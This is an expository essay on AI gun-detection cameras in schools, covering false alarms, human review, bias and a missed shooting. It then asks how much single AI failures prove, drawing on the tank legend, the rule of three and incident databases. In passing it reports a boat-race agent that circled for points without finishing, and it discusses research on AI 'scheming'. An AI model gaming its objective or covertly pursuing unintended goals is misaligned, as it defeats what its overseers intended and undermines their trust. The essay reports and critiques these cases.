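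The Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%, according to the lawsuit. The chance that the object was a gun could have been far lower, because guns are rare. Suppose the developers calibrated the score on test pictures, half of which showed guns. A rating of 90% would then mean that a gun is nine times as likely as another object to get that score. If only one in 100,000 objects that people hold in front of school cameras is a gun, the chance that an object with that score is a gun is about 9 in 100,000. Omnilert may calculate its score differently, but any score that ignores how rare guns are will mislead the person reading it.

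The neighbouring city of Baltimore has published figures for a different technology, the walk-through Evolv scanners at the entrances of 27 high schools. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and about 30% trigger an alert, mostly for laptops, cans and drink containers. That is about 756,000 alerts over 180 days. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in part of the next. A city official suggested that they deter students from bringing weapons. That may be true, but it could also be that few students would have brought one or that the scanners missed some.

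### What review adds

Human review can greatly improve precision. In the example, with 454 false alerts and 0.9 real ones a year, reviewers who judged both kinds correctly 99% of the time would validate about 4.5 false alerts and 0.89 real ones. A validated alert would then have about a 1 in 6 chance of being real, and a cancelled alert would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance.

At Kenwood, police responded to a cancelled alert as if it had not been cancelled. Such a mistake can be unlikely for any single alert and still happen regularly. If someone forwards one in every thousand cancelled alerts, a district with 12 cancelled alerts a day will have such an incident about every 83 days.

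The 99% is also optimistic. A reviewer who sees hundreds of phones, umbrellas and crisp packets for every gun will come to expect harmless objects and may cancel a real alert. A district could measure this by secretly mixing staged pictures of guns into the alerts and counting how many the reviewers cancel, with a safeguard to keep those pictures from reaching the police.

### Whether the system is biased

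All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" in flagging the threat because, according to The Baltimore Banner, the software does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. ZeroEyes, a competitor, makes a similar argument in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, saying that its platform stores no personal or biometric data and does not use facial recognition.

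This reasoning is weak, because the face analysis programs that misclassified darker-skinned women more often than any other group did not take skin type as an input either. A gun detector could make more errors when a dark hand holds a dark object in poor light, or when its training pictures of armed people show one group more than another.

But the incident does not prove bias. Suppose that Black students account for 40% of the time students spend in view of the cameras. An unbiased system would still flag a Black student in 40% of its false alerts, so one such alert is almost no evidence of bias. We could learn much more from a year of false alerts. If half of that year's 2,160 false alerts concerned Black students, they would be falsely flagged 1.5 times as often per hour on camera as everyone else. The margin of error on that half would be only about two percentage points, or somewhat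 more if the same people or cameras triggered many of the alerts.

The district may already have the images needed for this count. It would also need to compare schools with similar cameras and lighting, since camera placement could cause a higher rate. Staged tests should measure how often the system misses a replica gun held by people with different skin tones.

Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The relevant figures are the shares of alerts, broken down by race, that Omnilert's team approves, that district staff validate, and that someone passes to the police after a cancellation. An audit of the software can't provide these figures. One district probably has too few alerts passed to the police after a cancellation to compare them by race.

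### The gun that raised no alert

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, the same company's system failed to raise an alert during a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in the cafeteria in 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself.

Omnilert told Undark that the gun "was not brandished within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection". This does not rule out that cameras without the software captured it, and the company now recommends enabling detection on all eligible cameras. A spokesman for the Nashville school district gave a different explanation, saying that the images were not close enough for an accurate reading, according to *School shooting survivor sues AI gun detection firm failed to spot weapon*.

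Both explanations describe sensing limits, but the remedies differ. If the gun was out of view, the school needed metal detectors or the software on more cameras. If it was too far away, sharper cameras could have helped. A camera with a 90-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across captures a strip 40 metres wide at a distance of 20 metres. A pistol 20 centimetres long then spans about 10 pixels, compared with 38 pixels at 5 metres.

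At Kenwood, staff took one to two minutes to review the alert, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call. Both steps took longer than 17 seconds, so even a perfect detector could have helped only if a camera had seen the gun before the shooting began.

A survivor has sued Omnilert over its marketing. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, the most important claim may be that the company did not warn schools about known limits involving camera placement, lighting and distance. Omnilert could be liable for this even if the software worked as designed.

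In Florida, another vendor's system mistook a clarinet for a gun. A clarinet is long, dark and tubular like a rifle barrel, so this mistake is easier to understand than the one with the bag of crisps. A vendor can add pictures of both objects to its training data, but students will carry other objects that nobody has thought to include.

### What the vendors have published

Omnilert has claimed, without giving an error rate, that its software reduces false positives by distinguishing guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 guns, a count that combines real weapons with toys and replicas. The count is weak evidence of accuracy without the number of guns the system missed and the number of harmless objects it flagged.

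Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in real settings. There is little or no evidence that they have prevented a school shooting. In a 2024 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the company Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products.

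To judge a camera system, a school would need the number of false alerts per camera per month, before and after each stage of review. It would also need to know how long each alert takes and what share of staged guns the system detects at different distances, in different light and when a hand partly covers them. Someone other than the vendor should run the tests in working schools.

Maryland is conducting a two-year study of weapon detection in its middle and high schools. But the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) states that the published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools and districts, which state law protects. So parents in Baltimore County may not find their district's error rates in those reports.

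### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Omnilert defends its approach by saying that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This is a good reason to show doubtful images to a reviewer, because a mistake there costs a few minutes of someone's time. Sending armed officers needs stronger evidence. Let C be the expected harm of a police response to a false alarm, and B the harm that a response to a real gun would prevent. A response does more good than harm on average if

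chance that the alert is real > C / (C + B).

If B is 1,000 times C, the threshold is about 0.1%. In the earlier example, an unreviewed alert has a 0.2% chance of being real, which is just enough to justify a response. A cancelled alert has a 0.002% chance, which is far too low. If B is only 100 times C, the threshold rises to about 1%, and only a validated alert exceeds it.

People will disagree about B and C, and both are easy to misjudge. B includes only the harm from a school shooting that an earlier warning would prevent, which at Antioch might have been nothing. C includes the fear of everyone involved and a small chance that officers shoot someone. The lawsuit quotes an officer thanking the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". Allen later went into therapy, and he avoids the benches where police detained him.

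The district still uses Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The contract costs about $870,000 a year, which could pay for other protection. Jason Stoddard, who runs school safety in another Maryland county, told Fortune (2024) that AI weapons detection is "absolutely wonderful" but probably not the priority for most schools. He pointed out that setting aside state money for such products leaves less for electronic door locks, shatter-resistant windows, communication systems and security staff.

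## How much one failure can prove

Baltimore County's gun detector had produced thousands of alerts by the time one made international news. People have long disagreed about how much one such case can prove, often using the tank story as their example, though it probably never happened as it is usually told.

### Four views of the tank story

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used the tank story in 1992 to argue that neural networks lack human common sense. Many rules fit any set of examples, and people mostly agree on which one is reasonable. In the passage reproduced in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, they conclude that a network would share this sense only if it also shared the brain's size, structure and socialisation. Even if the story were true, it couldn't establish this, because it concerns one network and one set of photographs, and the researchers could have removed the misleading cue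 by photographing the forest on more days.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used the story as a parable about learning from labelled examples and supported it with a counting argument. A black-and-white picture of 2 by 2 pixels can take only 16 forms, but there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort those forms into "tank" and "no tank". If a developer labels ten of the forms, 2^6 = 64 ways of sorting still fit the labels. For any unlabelled form, half of the 64 give "tank" and half give "no tank". The labels alone therefore can't determine how a network classifies new pictures, which also depends on which rules the training procedure favours.

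This reasoning holds whether or not anyone trained a tank detector, and Yudkowsky wrote that the parable "might or might not be fact". But counting the possible rules doesn't show how often real training picks a bad one.

Fraser, who thought the truth of the story hardly mattered, claimed that nobody can tell whether a network with more than a few dozen neurons has memorised its examples or is cheating in some other way. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, this claim is about what people can find out in practice, so it needs real evidence. Later evidence counts against it, such as the padding shortcut that Lapuschkin's group found in a neural network.

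Gwern argues against telling the story as a useful untruth. An invented failure doesn't show how common or serious dataset bias is, and people who develop diagnostic tools need real failures to test them on. The story also misleadingly suggests that networks are toys whose mistakes are amusing and easy to spot. Networks can pick up compression traces in photographs, for example, that no person looking at the pictures would notice. A single true story doesn't show how common dataset bias is either.

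Gwern would rather warn people about badly specified goals, which more data can't fix. In one example, a program that earned points for hitting targets in a boat race went in circles to keep hitting them and never finished the race. Gwern considers such errors far more common than serious dataset bias, but supports this with another list of anecdotes, which can't establish a rate either.

### What a single case can do

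One well-documented failure can refute a claim that something never happens. The Kenwood incident, for example, disproves any claim that cancelling an alert always keeps the police away. A case can also suggest a mechanism to test. After a heatmap highlighted a copyright mark, researchers tested the mark's effect by pasting it onto a picture of a car.

A single case usually can't establish a cause, as the unexplained "gorillas" label in Google Photos shows. It can when someone changes one thing and observes the result, as DeGrave's group did when they swapped the markers on two X-rays.

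A single case also can't support a comparison. The Kenwood alert doesn't show whether Omnilert's software makes more mistakes than a competitor's, or than a guard watching the same screens. Comparing them would require testing each on the same footage.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) applies similar reasoning to reports of AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It compares them with early research on whether apes can learn language. The ape researchers collected so much data that they could easily pick out impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird". Without a count of the sign pairs that made no sense, nobody can tell whether she had combined two ideas or made two unrelated signs. The paper asks for control conditions, and notes that one well-known scheming experiment was originally presented only as an existence proof.

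### The rule of three

Even a perfect test record leaves room for failures, and statisticians have a quick way to calculate how much. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300 = 1%. A system that failed 1% of the time would have no failures in 300 trials only 4.9% of the time. A failure rate of 0.5% is still quite possible, because such a system would have no failures 22% of the time.

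The trials have to be independent. Five minutes of video at one frame a second gives 300 frames, but if they all show the same empty corridor, they amount to little more than one trial. The trials must also resemble the cases the classifier will be used on. A detector that recognises tanks by the weather could pass 300 tests on photographs from the original two days and then fail on photographs from a third day.

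A similar calculation works for a test with one failure, as long as the number of trials is known.

| Independent trials | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 2.1 million |

A news report of a failure rarely gives the number of trials, so any row of the table could apply. The reporter also started with the failure instead of choosing a system and counting its mistakes. If the same mistake by any of a thousand systems would have been reported, the relevant number of trials includes those of all thousand.

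Developers can also break the rule by testing until the results look good. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, and its developer restarts the count after every failure and stops at the first run of 300 successes. The developer will eventually get such a run, after about 1,940 tests on average, even though the system never improved.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method that lets developers check the result after every test. It puts an upper bound on the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. The method works like a series of bets against the claim that this chance is still at least u. A gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each test multiplies it by

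1 + λ(u − x),

where x is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A developer can therefore stop as soon as it does.

With u = 1%, λ = 1 and no new failures, the capital passes 20 after 302 tests, about as many as in the rule of three. But one new kind of failure cuts the capital to a hundredth of its value. Li and colleagues therefore average over many bet sizes and starting points, which takes more tests but recovers better from early failures. They tried the method on records of coding sessions with AI systems, and it also applies to image classifiers. It can allow for a difference between the tests and real use if the developer knows what the difference is. It could not have allowed for the weather in the tank story, because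 nobody knew that the weather mattered.

### How failures reach the public

Newspapers can keep reporting a classifier's errors at the same rate even after it improves greatly. Suppose a classifier makes 10 million decisions a day and gets one in a million wrong, which is 70 errors a week. If newspapers print one amusing error a week, they have 70 to choose from. If the developer then removes 90% of the errors, seven remain each week, and the papers can still print one.

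Databases of failures have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. One research site supplies the largest share of its records, and companies that disclose their failures properly are more visible in it than those that don't. People seldom report safeguards that worked. The registry also gives each event one record, however many victims it had. It concludes that none of its counts can be used to estimate how common failures are or how risky a particular company's products are.

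A program that sorts entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk has filed the tank story under AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. That category would be wrong even if the story were true, because a classifier that responds to the weather is simply inaccurate. The database has also changed its definition of an incident, and in 2022 it listed earlier incidents that had been reclassified as "issues". A graph of incidents per year could therefore change even if the number of failures stayed the same.

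Some well-known failures, such as those of the husky classifier and the networks trained on Waterbirds, come from models that researchers deliberately set up to fail. These experiments are useful for testing a remedy, but it is misleading to retell them as accidents.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to make anecdotes more reliable in *AI Finds A Way*, which collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour, mostly from systems that learn by trial and error. For 16 cases, the researchers involved gave new first-hand accounts. The rest come from interviews and publications, and the paper lists the source of each one. It mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a system will deceive or threaten people.

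This removes the main weakness of the tank story, since readers can find out who saw what. But Dharna and colleagues also conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI. Their cases show that it occurs in several fields but not that it is common, because they chose 26 striking cases from a field that trains enormous numbers of models.

### The insect classifier as evidence

Thomas Dietterich's classifier, which used bubbles in alcohol to tell insects apart, is better evidence than the tank story because he ran the project himself and described what went wrong. He was embarrassed to have made what he called "the oldest mistake in the book", so he seems to have known the tank story already. Knowing it didn't prevent the mistake, though it may have helped him recognise it.

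Randomising the order of the photographs, as he advised, would make the day a photograph was taken much less useful for guessing its class. Suppose the students photographed one of the 54 classes each day. A network that recognised the day from the bubbles could then identify the class. If they had photographed the specimens in random order instead, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many classes, and recognising the day would have given little more than the 2% accuracy of a random guess.

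*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists another case that the researchers partly documented themselves. In 2016 Wu and Zhang claimed that a network could tell criminals from other people by their faces. They first gave the impression that all the pictures were similar identity photographs. After criticism, they explained that the criminals' pictures were government portraits, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. The network could therefore have learned to recognise where a picture came from. Nobody has shown that it did, because a direct test would need pictures of both groups from the same source.

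### Gwern's case that such failures are now unlikely

Gwern, writing mainly about the networks of 2017, claimed that a network trained in the normal way would be very unlikely to learn overall brightness and still reach users. Gwern also claimed that dataset bias in general, although real, does not seem particularly serious or common.

First, developers usually standardise pixel values, and Gwern expects this to remove differences in brightness, but it does so only if they standardise each picture separately. Many instead subtract the whole collection's average from each pixel value and divide by the collection's standard deviation. If these are 125 and 50, a dim picture with the value 100 throughout becomes −0.5 and a brighter one with the value 150 becomes +0.5, so the network can still tell them apart.

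Data augmentation is a better safeguard, because a network can't rely on brightness if the training program keeps changing it at random. Stojnić and colleagues reduced the influence of camera and file traces by adding colour changes, blur and greyscale images. They also found that removing parts of the usual augmentation often increased that influence. DINOv2, one of the encoders least sensitive to these traces, was developed with the same three additions.

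But augmentation protects a classifier only against the kinds of change it includes. Brightening a picture of an insect does not remove the bubbles, and strong augmentation alone did not help the ResNet-50 that Baek's group tested on real photographs.

Gwern also points out that convolutional networks, which build their answers from small local patterns, tend to respond to edges and shapes rather than averages. This makes brightness a less likely shortcut. But the same tendency could make rulers, hospital markers and copyright marks easier to learn as cues, because they all have sharp edges.

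The argument from scale has more support. Gwern expects that a collection with many classes, photographers and cameras will contain few tricks that work throughout, and that a network trained on it first will keep useful habits when a developer adapts it to a smaller task. Neuhaus's group found that networks trained on a larger ImageNet collection relied less on cues such as bird feeders. Results from Stojnić and colleagues show that a network can also learn to discard a cue that is of little use for its task. They measured how well the compression setting could be identified from each of five successive stages of a ResNet-50. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the information was clearest in the middle stages and then faded. In a network trained on pictures whose compression the researchers had strongly linked to their classes, it kept getting clearer through the last stage.

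Other results show the limits of scale. Pretraining on ImageNet did not stop networks from relying on the background in Waterbirds. Gwern's own list includes a fish identification competition in which a network pretrained on ImageNet seemed to solve the task almost at once, but failed on the validation pictures because it had relied on the boat in the photograph to predict the kind of fish.

Adding more photographers doesn't remove habits they share. In captioned pictures from the web, Stojnić and colleagues found that birds and kitchens differ in typical exposure time, and weddings and eyewear in typical aperture. Networks trained on computer-generated pictures, all saved with the same compression settings, were still about as sensitive to compression as networks trained on real photographs, perhaps because the image generator had reproduced traces from its own training pictures.

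Gwern expects developers to notice a bad shortcut before release, either from a heatmap or because the network can't locate the object it reports. This happened with the insects, but in experiments by Adebayo's group, heatmaps often failed to separate sound models from defective ones. Having the network locate the object is a good check for reliance on brightness or a background, but a weaker one when the misleading cue is on or beside the object. At Kenwood, Omnilert's software correctly located an object in a boy's hand but misidentified it as a possible gun.

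The last reason is that dataset bias tends to limit itself, because a system's mistakes become new training examples. This only happens when someone notices the mistakes and supplies the right answers. People check gun alerts every day and can correct the false ones, but a gun that the software misses may leave no record. Similarly, a clinic gets a laboratory result for a mole that a doctor removes, but often not for one that the network wrongly clears.

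Microsoft's face analysis program made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women after the first public audit, so correction can be fast. But Microsoft made the correction only after outsiders had assembled the test pictures and published the results, and Amazon's program did badly in the second audit.

Gwern is also reassured by Torralba and Efros's tests, in which classifiers performed worse on other datasets but never close to zero. This is good evidence that they had learned something useful. It is less reassuring in medicine or policing, where a modest average drop in performance can hide a very large drop for a small group.

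Finally, Gwern argues that if the problem were serious and common, people could name many systems in use that dataset bias had made entirely useless. That test is too strict, because it would miss the pneumonia networks, which lost accuracy at other hospitals without becoming useless. The shortage of public examples is also weak evidence because vendors rarely publish their error rates. Gwern makes a good case that a modern network would rarely learn brightness alone. The argument that dataset bias is not a common problem is much weaker, though no survey of systems in use has measured how common it is.

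### When a failure is out of date

A well-documented failure can still mislead readers if a better system has since replaced the one that failed. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, found this problem in research on language systems. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that small additions to a text could make reading-comprehension programs give wrong answers. The best program they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original texts and 39 on the harder of two altered versions, while a 2019 system scored 89 and 69. Yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

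Careful analysis also takes time. Bowman looked at ten papers examining pretrained language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and half covered only BERT, from 2018. A reader who compares the failures in such papers with the successes of new models is comparing two generations of models. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model of similar design scored 96%.

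Bowman acknowledges that exaggerated praise is a problem too, but argues that exaggerated criticism can backfire. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe researchers who call it useless, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about harm. Society may also prepare badly for systems that work better than it expects.

He proposes that anyone describing a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current models, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. The table gives these details for three image classifiers.

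| Failure | What failed | Much weaker than current models? | Designed to trick it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and snow | A simple classifier fitted to 20 photographs | Yes | Yes, through the choice of training pictures |
| Horses and the copyright mark | A Fisher vector classifier | Yes | No, the marks were already in the benchmark |
| The bag of crisps | A commercial gun detector in use in 2025 | Unknown without an error rate | No |

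Bowman's third question matters because a test made only of a model's mistakes gives that model a score of zero, however rare its mistakes are, and similar models will also do badly on it. Spurious ImageNet has a milder form of this problem, since its pictures were also selected from ones that classifiers had got wrong.

One reply to Bowman is that newer models can repeat old failures in new forms. A background can mislead a bird classifier, and a vision-language model can answer "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog in a picture has. The designs are years apart, but in both cases the usual association overrides what the picture shows. If the best cue in the training data is a bad one, training pushes a newer network to use it just as it did older ones. Bowman himself saw no reason to expect that larger models would resolve social biases.

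He also points out that developers try to preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and to eliminate failures. An old success is therefore better evidence about a new model than an old failure, at least where developers know about the failure and have tried to fix it. The reading-comprehension scores give some support to both sides. Between 2017 and 2019 the error rate on the altered texts fell by about half, but the newer system still scored 20 points lower on the harder version than on the originals.
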